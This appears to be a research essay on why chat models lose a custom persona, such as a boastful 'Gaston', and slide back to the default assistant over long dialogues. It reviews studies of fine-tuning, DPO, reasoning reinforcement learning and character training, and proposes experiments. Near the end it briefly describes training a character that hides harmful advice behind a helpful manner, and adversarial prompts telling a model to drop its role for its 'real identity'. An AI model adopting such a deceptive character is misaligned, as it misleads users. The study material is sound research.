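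Reinforcement learning alone still narrowed ordinary replies in some models. Three of the six RL-Zero models lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's diversity on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Those three were trained with rewards for code, precise instructions and the general mix. The longer code run lost only about 2% on the same prompts, so the loss did not simply grow with the number of training steps.

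### Variety is not persistence

Karouzos and colleagues compared only separate answers, so a model they found narrower could be better at holding a character. Suppose 16 users each ask a model playing Gaston for a shortbread recipe. If all 16 receive nearly the same boastful reply, the replies have very little diversity, but the model has stayed fully in character. A base model might give 16 very different replies because it has not stayed in character.

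Their results bear on reversion only if a narrow default is harder to leave, or harder to stay away from over many turns. The DPO runs by Dierking and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about that assumption, because a model trained under a strong penalty adopted a one-sided default but remained steerable.

Olmo 3's training also included some role-play, which a diversity score doesn't measure. Ettinger and colleagues found so much role-play in the WildChat prompts for reinforcement learning that they limited each character to ten examples. One character had appeared 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 examples. A judge model scored the replies to open-ended chat prompts and may have rewarded staying in character.

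### An experiment that would decide the matter

The experiment outlined earlier, which varies the data and the optimization pressure independently, would measure reversion directly. With the KL penalty as the source of pressure, it could work as follows:

1. **Choose a clean starting point.** Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces late in Olmo 3's base training, so the released base model may already resemble an assistant. Researchers could start from an earlier checkpoint and train it on long ordinary documents until it can handle a long dialogue.
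2. **Build two fine-tuning datasets.** A single teacher writes the uniform one, while many people and models write the varied one, including its long persona conversations. Both datasets need the same number of long conversations. Otherwise, the varied one would also give more practice at long dialogues.
3. **Train each dataset under a strong and a weak penalty.** The base model should be the reference throughout, so that the penalty never protects the assistant.
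4. **Keep the later training the same.** All four versions would go through DPO on the same pairs, which slightly favor the assistant's voice, and then reinforcement learning on the same problems. Each version would keep its own penalty weight.
5. **Run the same long dialogues on every checkpoint.** The method of Luz de Araujo and colleagues would work here.

The researchers should set the two penalties by how far each model moves from the base, because a penalty can be too strong to be useful. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, the Skywork-OR1 project found that its penalty soon pulled the model almost all the way back to its reference model, and the mathematics score stopped improving. The researchers would learn little about the assistant persona from a model that had barely learned to answer questions.

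*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compares four stages of OLMo 2. It gives the base model a plain prompt and the later stages their own chat template, so a difference between the base model and the next stage could come from either the template or the training. Every checkpoint should therefore be run on the same plain transcript, and those with a chat template should be run again using it.

Let R be the amount of reversion from the start to the end of the dialogues. The effect of the data is the average R of the two uniform versions minus the average R of the two varied versions. The effect of the penalty is the average R under the weak penalty minus the average R under the strong one. The table shows three possible outcomes, with invented values of R.

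| Outcome | Uniform, strong penalty | Uniform, weak penalty | Varied, strong penalty | Varied, weak penalty | Effect of data | Effect of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data matter most | 30 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| Penalty matters most | 10 | 40 | 10 | 35 | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| Reversion requires both causes | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

In the last row, a weak penalty is harmful only when the data are uniform. Optimization would then be amplifying a preference that came from the data, so it would make little sense to argue over which explanation is correct. If all four versions reverted about equally, and the base model moved toward the same assistant profile, pretraining would probably be the cause.

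Training each version three times and saving checkpoints after fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning would produce 36 models, or 37 with the base model. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran 36 dialogues per model. Using the same design here would take 1,332 dialogues and about 136,000 replies, not counting test questions.

Training would probably take more compute than testing. Ettinger and colleagues needed about six days just for the reinforcement learning stage of Think 7B, even after improving their software. A smaller model would need less compute, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes taking a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through late pretraining and all three later stages with public data. But a model that small might play Gaston too poorly at the start for anyone to measure a decline.

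Researchers could start by running the long dialogues on the 13 existing checkpoints, which would require no new training. The most useful comparison would be between Instruct before and after DPO, where average diversity fell by 23 percentage points. If the post-DPO model lost the Gaston persona faster, the drop in diversity might be a useful warning sign of reversion. Otherwise, diversity scores would be a poor guide to how well a model keeps a persona.

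## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning deepen the pull?

Reinforcement learning narrowed Olmo 3 much less than fine-tuning did, even in the RL-Zero versions, which had no other post-training. There are still reasons to expect reasoning-focused reinforcement learning to weaken a persona. Developers run it for many steps, often without a KL penalty. It also trains the model to write out its reasoning before it replies, usually in the methodical tone of someone solving a problem. If a model playing Gaston begins with "The user wants a shortbread recipe, so I should list the ingredients", it has already written a passage out of character before Gaston speaks.

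Reinforcement learning for reasoning might not deepen the pull toward the assistant persona, because its reward doesn't directly favor any voice. A program that checks whether x is 5 gives a boastful solution the same mark as a polite one. Binz and colleagues found a slightly larger loss of realism in reasoning models than in instruction-tuned ones, but the finished models they compared also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

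### When the voice affects the answer

A reward for correct answers can still affect the voice indirectly if a model solves more problems in one style than in another. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, describe this as a filter on styles. For a problem x, let μ(s, x) be the reference model's chance of a correct answer when it writes in style s. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the exponential formula gives

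π(s) ∝ π₀(s) · [1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) μ(s, x)].

Suppose a model told to play Gaston answers a math problem in his voice 80% of the time and in the assistant's voice 20%. Its answers are right 40% of the time in Gaston's voice and 80% of the time in the assistant's. At β = 0.2, training raises the assistant's share of answers from 20% to 33%. In the earlier example, where the model earned an extra point just for using the assistant's voice, training at the same β raised that share to 97%.

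Weakening the penalty further makes almost no difference here, because the assistant is right twice as often as Gaston, so its odds can at most double. A second round of training would also add little, because by then both voices would nearly always reach the right answer. The formula eliminates only a voice that is never right, so a character who can't do fractions is at much greater risk of elimination than Gaston.

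The calculation assumes that style and reasoning can be separated, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Ordinary reasoning training also includes few persona descriptions, so the filter would affect Gaston only if a change the model learned on plain math problems carried over to him.

### How far training moves a model without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a binary reward for correctness and no KL penalty. They repeated the training under dozens of settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the scores on six unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while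 supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. It explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. For the classifier, the researchers could work out which correct labels would move the network least. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so forgetting seems to depend more on how far training moves the model than on the training method.

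Reinforcement learning usually moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does because it is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward text it would almost never have produced. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training on a right-or-wrong reward leads to the always-correct model closest to the starting point. In the Gaston example, that model answers in his voice 67% of the time and in the assistant's 33%, at a KL divergence of 0.73 from the start. Fine-tuning on correct solutions written only in the assistant's voice would remove Gaston's voice, at a divergence of 1.83.

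Leaving out the KL penalty is therefore less drastic than the strong-optimization view suggests, because sampling from the model's own answers also helps keep the model close to its starting point. This may help explain why Olmo 3 lost so little diversity during reinforcement learning. Like the penalty, however, this sampling preserves the assistant persona if the model already has it when reinforcement learning begins.

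The theorem also describes an ideal that real training can miss, as happened when GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded two numbers equally. The result also does not limit how far a long training run on many tasks can move a model. The six tests covered knowledge, common sense, code and following instructions, but none involved a persona.

### One model before and after training on mathematics

Oh and colleagues come closest to a before-and-after test of personas. They used different methods to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same grade-school math problems, then tested each copy on PersonaGym, a benchmark that asks a model questions relevant to its assigned persona. Two judge models scored the answers, and higher scores are better.

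| Training on math problems | Persona consistency | Linguistic habits | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 2.44 | 2.76 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.53 | 2.31 | 2.39 |
| Fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3-32B | 3.12 | 2.19 | 2.76 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.06 | 2.13 | 2.79 |
| Reinforcement learning with a persona in every prompt | 3.41 | 2.44 | 2.87 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning weakens role-play, but their evidence is slight. Persona consistency fell by 0.13, while the average of the five tests rose a little. The reported scores all fit averages of 32 whole-number ratings, which is what two judges would produce if each rated the 16 test personas once. If the scores were calculated this way, consistency fell by four rating points in total. The score for linguistic habits, which measures whether the model talks like the character,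 fell more, and this fits the idea that the training favors a standard problem-solving style.

Supervised fine-tuning damaged persona consistency much more than reinforcement learning did, as *RL's Razor* would predict. But the amounts of training weren't equal, because supervised fine-tuning made three passes through the data and reinforcement learning made only one. The reinforcement learning runs were also short and used a KL penalty, so they can't show what a long run without the penalty would do.

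For the last row of the table, the researchers put a randomly chosen persona before each problem. The reward still depended only on the answer, yet persona consistency rose above its starting level. Training on mathematics therefore doesn't have to weaken a persona, and what the prompts contain may matter more than whether the reward depends on staying in character.

They also compared two released models playing a kindergartener solving math problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was more childlike in 50% of comparisons, and the reasoning model Qwen3-32B was more childlike in 33%. The models differ in developer, size and training data, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.

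### Role-play tests of reasoning models

The most extensive test of finished models is *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025), which ran 24 models on six role-play benchmarks. Seventeen were ordinary chat models, which answered both directly and after being told to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). The other seven were reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

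Step-by-step reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on two. The researchers examined cases in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had done worse with reasoning and identified two problems. In "attention diversion", the task draws the model's focus away from the role. In "linguistic style drift", structured, formal reasoning makes the reply formal too. Because the researchers selected only failures, their analysis doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

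The table compares versions of four models on CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters and an automatic scorer. The distilled versions learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Chat version, direct answer | Chat version, step-by-step reasoning | Distilled reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.08 | 2.99 | 2.70 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.96 | 3.04 | 2.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.89 | 2.67 | 2.38 |
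| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.90 | 2.70 | 2.63 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are unsuitable for role-play, but their results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The models that scored lowest in every row of the table were distilled, which is supervised fine-tuning on another model's output. The three other reasoning models had no matching version from before their reasoning training. The nearest comparison is between QwQ-32B-Preview, at 2.78, and Qwen2.5 32B, at 2.96. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 2.56, about the same as the older GPT-4 Turbo at 2.52.

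Some of the lowest scores on the other benchmarks may reflect scoring errors rather than role-play. On English multiple-choice questions about a character's knowledge, DeepSeek-R1 scored 47%, but the Llama 70B model distilled from it scored 97%. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 83% to 46% when it was told to reason. Differences this large suggest that the scoring program sometimes failed to find the chosen option in a long answer. All of these models also date from early 2025 or before.

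### Training or visible reasoning?

A reasoning model could play Gaston badly because training changed it, or because the reasoning it has just written interferes. The table above roughly separates these explanations, since its middle column adds visible reasoning without new training. In both Qwen models and the smaller Llama, more of the decline came with distillation than with reasoning on request. In Llama 70B, most of the decline appeared with reasoning alone.

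Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Character*, made a cleaner comparison by varying how much a single model reasoned. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a reasoning model's role-play replies and the reasoning behind them, then tested it on CharacterBench, which covers memory, personality, emotion and other aspects of role-play. They forced longer reasoning by replacing the signal to stop with words such as "wait".

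| Reasoning at the time of answering | Overall score | Consistency with the character's traits | Memory consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 3.49 | 4.06 | 3.69 |
| Short and fixed | 3.51 | 4.17 | 3.75 |
| Normal | 3.57 | 4.14 | 3.81 |
| Forced to continue | 3.05 | 2.58 | 2.59 |

Normal reasoning slightly improved the role-play. Even when it didn't reason, the model kept most of its advantage over a version trained on the dataset's original replies without reasoning, which scored 3.19. That advantage may simply come from better replies in the training data.

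Forced reasoning made the model much worse at playing the character, mainly in traits and memory, while its scores for moral behavior rose slightly. These results are consistent with a return to the safe assistant, but without a no-persona baseline, general confusion could explain them equally well. The model had also never learned to reason past its usual stopping point, unlike a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

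Tests on newer models whose reasoning can be switched on and off suggest a small effect. In *OmniSimulator* (2026), Qwen3 models imitating real users gained little or nothing from reasoning and sometimes did worse, often because the reasoning consisted of generic justifications. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, found that reasoning changed Gemma 4's ratings for qualities such as empathy by at most 0.10. That benchmark rates how pleasant a model is to talk to, which is only loosely related to playing a character.

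Reasoning might even help a model keep its role under pressure. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), models tried to talk one another out of their answers, and those with reasoning switched on gave in less often, by 3.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 10.4 on another. Reasoning could similarly help a model playing a Socratic tutor hold out when a student keeps demanding the solution, but only if it leads the model back to the tutor's position rather than the assistant's.

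Earlier turns can influence which kind of reasoning a model uses. *PersonaDual* (2026) describes a model that chooses between a general mode of reasoning and one that draws on personal information about the user. Its choice for a second question always matched the one it would have made without any history when the first question called for the personal mode, but only 84.3% of the time when the first question was general. This resembles the way recipes and travel plans weaken the Gaston persona, although the test had only two turns and the model wasn't playing a character.

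### Rewarding reasoning about the character

If the difficulty is that the model reasons in a problem-solver's voice, developers can train it to reason with the character in mind. Tang and colleagues did this without reinforcement learning in *Thinking in Character*. They had a reasoning model produce examples that kept the character's emotions, experiences, standpoint and motives in view, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them. They then trained Llama to prefer logical reasoning in analytical scenes and more personal reasoning in dramatic ones. Its CharacterBench score rose from 3.57 to 3.69.

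*Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to the reasoning itself. Before replying, the model has to state which of ten elements of its character, such as worldview or emotion, matters most at that moment, and describe it. The model earns a reward for choosing the same element as a reference answer and for describing it in similar words. A further reward depends on how closely the final reply matches a reference reply.

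With only 650 training examples, the CharacterBench score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3.73 to 3.83, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.59. Memory consistency improved most, from 3.94 to 4.44. Ratings for how human the character seemed fell slightly, from 3.12 to 3.03. The training examples came from the same benchmark as the test, which may have contributed to the gains.

This reward encourages the model to keep the character's details in mind, but not necessarily to think as the character. "Focus on style: Gaston is boastful" could earn the full reward and still be an assistant's note about Gaston. Such notes may be enough to maintain the persona, since writing one before every reply would repeat the persona description throughout a long conversation. The researchers didn't test whether this makes a persona last longer.

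Other methods guide the reasoning or check the spoken lines. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) has the model interpret the interaction, consider the character's feelings and then plan a reply. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a judge to check whether a speaker's current line contradicts earlier ones. This check could miss a slow return to the assistant persona, because a model playing Gaston might gradually become polite without ever contradicting an earlier line.

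### A test on the same checkpoints

No published study appears to measure how long a persona lasts in the same model before and after reasoning training. In their test, Oh and colleagues didn't track a persona through a long conversation.

Researchers could test this directly by running the same Gaston dialogues on the Olmo 3 Think checkpoints from just before and just after reinforcement learning, once with normal reasoning and once with an empty reasoning block. If Gaston faded faster after reinforcement learning even with the empty block, the training would be responsible. If he faded faster only with normal reasoning, the visible reasoning would be the more likely cause.

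They would also have to decide whether to keep earlier reasoning in the conversation. If they kept it, after 50 rounds the model might be continuing a text with far more writing in the voice of a careful problem-solver than in Gaston's. Running the dialogues again without that reasoning would show how much it contributes to the pull toward the default persona.

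## Are long dialogues unfamiliar because training conversations are short?

A chat model that has played Gaston for 50 rounds is probably doing something it never did in training, whether or not it uses visible reasoning. If nearly all post-training conversations end after a few rounds, the model has had almost no training on replies this late in a dialogue. The persona might then fade because the model, in an unfamiliar situation, falls back on the assistant's voice, which it has practiced most.

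Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They attributed the loss of instructions over a conversation to training on text continuation or single-round RLHF, which does not match open-ended dialogue with users. They did not test this explanation by changing the training.

### How long the training conversations are

Open datasets support the premise that training conversations are short. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) counts the turns in two fine-tuning datasets, Tulu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and SmolTalk from Hugging Face. Ettinger and colleagues list the sources of Dolci Instruct, the data for Olmo 3 Instruct. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) describe the fine-tuning part of Dolci Instruct as primarily single-turn, and they also built a multi-turn dataset. *Close the Loop* (2025) describes synthetic dialogues for teaching models to use software tools.

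| Dataset | Length of conversations |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3, fine-tuning | 870,819 with one round (95.5%), 40,963 with more (4.5%) |
| SmolTalk, fine-tuning | Mostly more than one round |
| Dolci Instruct, fine-tuning | Mainly one round, with no set labelled as multi-turn |
| Dolci Instruct, DPO | Two sets labelled as multi-turn, with 5,000 prompts each |
| TurnWiseData | 2 to 8 user turns |
| *Close the Loop*, multi-turn part | 4,965 dialogues of 2 to 15 turns, 7.8 on average |

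Dolci's fine-tuning data also include 302,406 prompts from WildChat, and some of those real conversations continued past the first reply. But WildChat can't provide many examples of round 80 either, since almost all its conversations are shorter than the 102-round test dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues. Commercial models may be trained on longer conversations than these open datasets contain.

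### Three ways to lose a persona late

A persona can fail late in a conversation even if round 80 is no harder than round 1. Suppose a model playing Gaston has a chance p of slipping into the assistant's voice in each reply, whatever came before. Its chance of getting through n rounds without a slip is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the persona survives 100 rounds 37% of the time. If p is 0.1%, it survives 90% of the time. A researcher who recorded only whether the persona survived would see it fail much more often in long conversations than in short ones.

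If long conversations are unfamiliar to the model, the chance of a slip should instead rise as the conversation gets longer. A third possibility is self-reinforcement, in which one assistant-like reply in the history makes another more likely. The table compares simple versions of the three explanations, using invented slip rates.

| Chance of a slip | No slip by round 20 | By round 50 | By round 100 | Replies in the assistant's voice at round 20 | At round 50 | At round 100 |
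|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: always 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Rising: from 0.02% in round 1 to 2% in round 100 | 96% | 77% | 36% | 0.4% | 1% | 2% |
| Self-reinforcing: 1% after a reply in character, 90% after a slip | 82% | 61% | 37% | 8% | 9% | 9% |

By round 100, all three versions give almost the same chance that the model hasn't slipped yet. The timing of the first slip can't distinguish the constant version from the self-reinforcing one, because they differ only in what happens afterwards. The share of replies in the assistant's voice can. If the chance of slipping were constant, that share wouldn't change over the dialogue, and average fidelity would stay flat. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that fidelity fell, so independent slips at a constant rate can't be the whole explanation.

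Researchers could test whether earlier lapses cause later ones, or whether the chance of a lapse rises regardless, by replacing every lapse with an in-character reply before continuing the conversation. If late replies still slipped out of character more often than early ones, earlier lapses could not explain the increase. The cause might then be that long dialogues are unfamiliar to the model, or that the persona description has less influence in a longer text.

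The Socratic tutors that Shao and colleagues tested abandoned their role in 68% of mathematics dialogues of up to 16 turns. The timing of the first lapse gives a rough check on whether the risk rises during a dialogue. If the remaining dialogues all ran to 16 turns, a constant 6.9% chance of lapsing per turn would produce that failure rate, and the first lapse in the failed dialogues would come at turn 7.0 on average. If the chance rose in proportion to the turn number, the average would be 9.8. The paper's two averages, 7.12 and 8.12, are both closer to what a constant chance would produce.

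That is only weak evidence against unfamiliarity, because the students kept demanding the answer and 16 turns is not very long. If some dialogues were much harder than others, early failures in the hard ones could also hide a rise in the chance of failure within each dialogue.

### Attention to the system prompt

The persona description may lose influence because it gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. Attention is the set of weights, adding up to one, that a language model gives to earlier tokens when it writes a new one. Li and colleagues measured whether the system prompt's share of attention shrank over the conversation.

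Li and colleagues found that the share of LLaMA2-7B's attention going to the prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. They illustrate this with one of the model's many attention components, over 12 conversations. If the model spread its attention evenly, the share would instead fall with every token, whoever wrote it. A 100-token prompt would get 10% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a text of 10,000.

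One proposed explanation for the pattern uses a simplified mathematical model. In it, text that the language model writes stays in a narrow region of its internal space, close to the system prompt. The user's messages can fall outside that region and widen it, so the prompt becomes a smaller part of it. On this account, other people's text causes the decay. A base model that wrote a whole document alone would therefore avoid it, but one that had to answer a user's messages as Gaston presumably would not.

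Li and colleagues then tried to counteract the decay with split-softmax, a method that raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. They tested it on LLaMA2-chat-70B in 16-turn conversations and compared it with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. For the same drop in score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, split-softmax kept the model to its instructions at least as well as repetition did. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, and repetition better later on.

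The improvement makes attention decay a plausible contributor, but Li and colleagues call it a hypothesis, and strengthening the prompt might help regardless of what had weakened it. The models are also from 2023. Even if newer models show the same decay, it would explain only why Gaston's description loses influence, not why the assistant takes his place. The decay also doesn't depend on short training conversations, since a model trained on many long dialogues could still attend less to its prompt after each new message.

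### Lost by the second turn

Models also get worse at ordinary tasks when a conversation has several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one example, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses 2 every 15 minutes.

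Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower when the model received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message lowered performance by only about 5%, so splitting the instruction removed little information. The larger drop came mainly from inconsistency rather than lost ability. Scores in the models' best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

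The loss did not depend much on length, so this is weaker evidence that long conversations are unfamiliar than it first appears. The researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both models became unreliable with two pieces, and further splitting made little difference. If a model was trained almost entirely on single-round data, even the second round could be unfamiliar. That would explain an early drop followed by a plateau, but not why personas faded over dozens of rounds.

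The results fit self-reinforcement better. Laban and Hayashi found that models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on that answer when new information contradicted it. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the details in its first message, but 76.6% when the user revealed them gradually and then restated them all in a final message. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the 14-point loss must come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers. Similarly, a few recipes in the assistant's voice might keep influencing a model even after a reminder that it is Gaston.

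Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, arguing that the models misread what the user wants and have not lost any capability. If they are right, much of the performance loss may not occur in a persona dialogue, where the model receives the full description of Gaston at the start.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off during a conversation, whereas an accumulating problem should get worse with every turn. They measured drift as the KL divergence between a model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, given the same goal and conversation. This measures distance from another model, not loss of a persona or movement toward the default assistant.

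In one of the two tasks, models played customers with a fixed goal and a personal profile, such as someone exchanging a keyboard. In the other, models rewrote a passage under strict rules while the user increasingly pushed for a more informal style. Over roughly eight to ten turns, the divergence fluctuated without growing steadily. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered their average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge model's rating of how well they kept to their profile and goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

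To estimate the level at which drift settles, the researchers fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t),

where D(t) is the divergence at turn t. If b is negative, high values tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, and the change is zero at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, it rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

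Random variation could produce the negative slopes that Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force. If D(t) varies at random around a fixed average, an unusually high value will usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope will be about −1. Without reminders, the slopes were between −0.96 and −1.43. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, which taken literally would mean swings that get larger every turn. The fits therefore provide little evidence that anything pulls the models back.

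The absence of a steady rise is more convincing, and it shows that a conversation does not have to get worse with each turn. But a model that dropped its role in the first reply could also produce a flat line, and ten turns are weak evidence about a hundred. A plateau is also compatible with self-reinforcement. In the invented example above, the share of replies in the assistant's voice levels off at 9% because the model sometimes recovers from a slip.

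### Training on longer conversations

The most direct way to test whether short training conversations make long dialogues unfamiliar would be to lengthen those conversations and change nothing else. Graf and colleagues came closest to this with Olmo 3 7B, but they measured answer quality rather than whether a persona persisted.

The benchmark puts up to seven related exchanges before a question that makes sense by itself. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies, so every model continues from the same history. A judge compares each model's answer with the answer that model gives without the history. If the earlier exchanges did no harm, each answer should win about half the time.

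The researchers took the model after supervised fine-tuning and trained it on 10,000 more conversations, either with further fine-tuning or as part of DPO. They repeated this with the conversations cut to different maximum lengths. The table shows how often the answer given within a conversation won.

| Longest added conversation | More fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 30.1% | 35.0% |
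| 1 user turn | 40.2% | 38.9% |
| 2 user turns | 43.5% | 41.6% |
| 4 user turns | 41.8% | 42.9% |
| 8 user turns | 41.9% | 40.9% |

Fine-tuning on single-turn conversations produced most of the improvement, and that part did not come from practice at long dialogue. Adding a second turn helped a little more, but going from two turns to eight brought no consistent gain. Each figure comes from one evaluation run, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

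On a separate measure comparing the model's answers with GPT-4's, the fine-tuned model improved from 10.0% to 16.9% with single-turn data and to 20.7% with conversations of up to two turns. Graf and colleagues reasonably conclude that multi-turn data help beyond the effect of adding more chat data. They also found that answers got worse as conversations grew longer, and that multi-turn training slowed this decline. This supports a mild version of the view that long dialogues are unfamiliar because training conversations are short.

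The researchers stopped the benchmark at eight user turns to avoid measuring general difficulty with long texts, so it can't show whether training on eight turns, or on eighty, helps at round 80. No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether longer training conversations make a custom persona last longer.

Such an experiment could divide the same number of in-character replies into 4-round dialogues for one model and 64-round dialogues for another. If unfamiliarity causes the decline, the model trained on longer dialogues should stay in character as Gaston for longer. If self-reinforcement causes it, practice at recovering from slips might matter more than dialogue length. In the invented example, reducing the chance of a second slip from 90% to 50% would lower the long-run share of assistant replies from 9% to 2%. A developer could teach recovery with three-round dialogues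 in which the model slips once and then returns to character, provided that training rewards only the return.

### Same length, different results

Length cannot explain why the type of dialogue matters. In the hundred-round tests, models lost the persona faster in goal-oriented dialogues than in interviews with the same amount of text. Long interviews with a vampire are presumably rarer in post-training data than requests for recipes, so if unfamiliarity were the only cause, models should lose the persona faster in the interviews.

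Familiar requests plausibly bring out the familiar voice, which fits what Lu and colleagues found about the influence of the user's latest message. A defender of the idea that long dialogues are unfamiliar could use this to account for the assistant's return. But a recipe request is just as familiar in round 2 as in round 80, so this explains the return by the familiarity of the request, not the length of the dialogue.

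Fidelity in the goal-oriented dialogues was already significantly lower by round 7. Some training datasets include conversations of that length, so this early drop is also hard to explain by unfamiliarity.

Base models are also trained on few dialogues that run for a hundred rounds, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that these models can lose track of a speaker. If a shortage of long dialogues were enough to make a persona fade, a base model should lose Gaston as well. In that case, short training conversations could explain the loss of the character, but some other part of post-training would have to explain why the assistant replaces him.

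If base models learn to sustain a character from novels and plays, and post-training on short chats then weakens that skill, post-training would have a larger role under the unfamiliarity view. Mixing long stories and scripts into post-training should then help the model keep playing Gaston for longer, even if every example of the assistant stays the same.

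## What happens when another persona is trained in?

Mixing stories and scripts into post-training still leaves the assistant as the model's default character. Other experiments replace that character, which tests more directly whether the pull toward it comes from the intensity of post-training or from its content. If intensity causes the pull, more training of any kind should weaken custom personas, whereas if content does, training toward a different character should shift the pull to that character.

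The second result would refute only the simplest form of the strong-optimization view, which holds that intensive training returns a model to the assistant persona regardless of what the training rewards. There is already evidence against that claim, because Naous and colleagues trained language models to play the user, and the models mostly stayed in that role.

### Moving the default to a new character

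Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately shape the assistant's personality, a practice known as character training, but have not published the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version. They started from the chat models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B and trained a separate copy of each toward each of 11 characters. These included a sarcastic assistant, a poetic one, a loving one and one that hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner. The method has three stages:

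1. **Constitution.** The researchers write about ten statements in the first person. The humorous character's list includes being comfortable joking about its own imperfections.
2. **Distillation.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then treats the first set of answers as preferred and the second as rejected.
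3. **Introspection.** The newly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as an encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both sides. One pass of supervised fine-tuning on these texts completes the training.

The rejected answers in the second stage come from the ordinary assistant, so DPO pushes the model away from its old default as well as toward the new character. The researchers describe one set of training settings for all 11 characters, including a DPO penalty weight of 0.1, so the intensity of training stayed roughly the same across characters.

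To measure how the default persona had changed, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. A judge model inferred the choice from the reply, and the researchers used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training toward the loving character, so models with different defaults had acquired similar new ones. Traits opposed to the new character fell in the ranking, although the constitution described only the desired traits.

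The researchers then tried to make the models drop their characters by adding one of eight instructions to each of 500 prompts. One instruction, for example, told the model to ignore any role-play and answer in line with its "real identity". A classifier predicted which of the 11 characters each answer came from. Models that had only a system prompt often returned to the style of a generic helpful assistant. Steering the models' activations toward the character worked much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained models stayed in character best on average.

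When a user asks a model trained to play another persona for its real identity, the model answers in the trained character's voice. This shows which persona is the model's default, but it isn't a clean test of persistence because the user is asking the model to drop its character.

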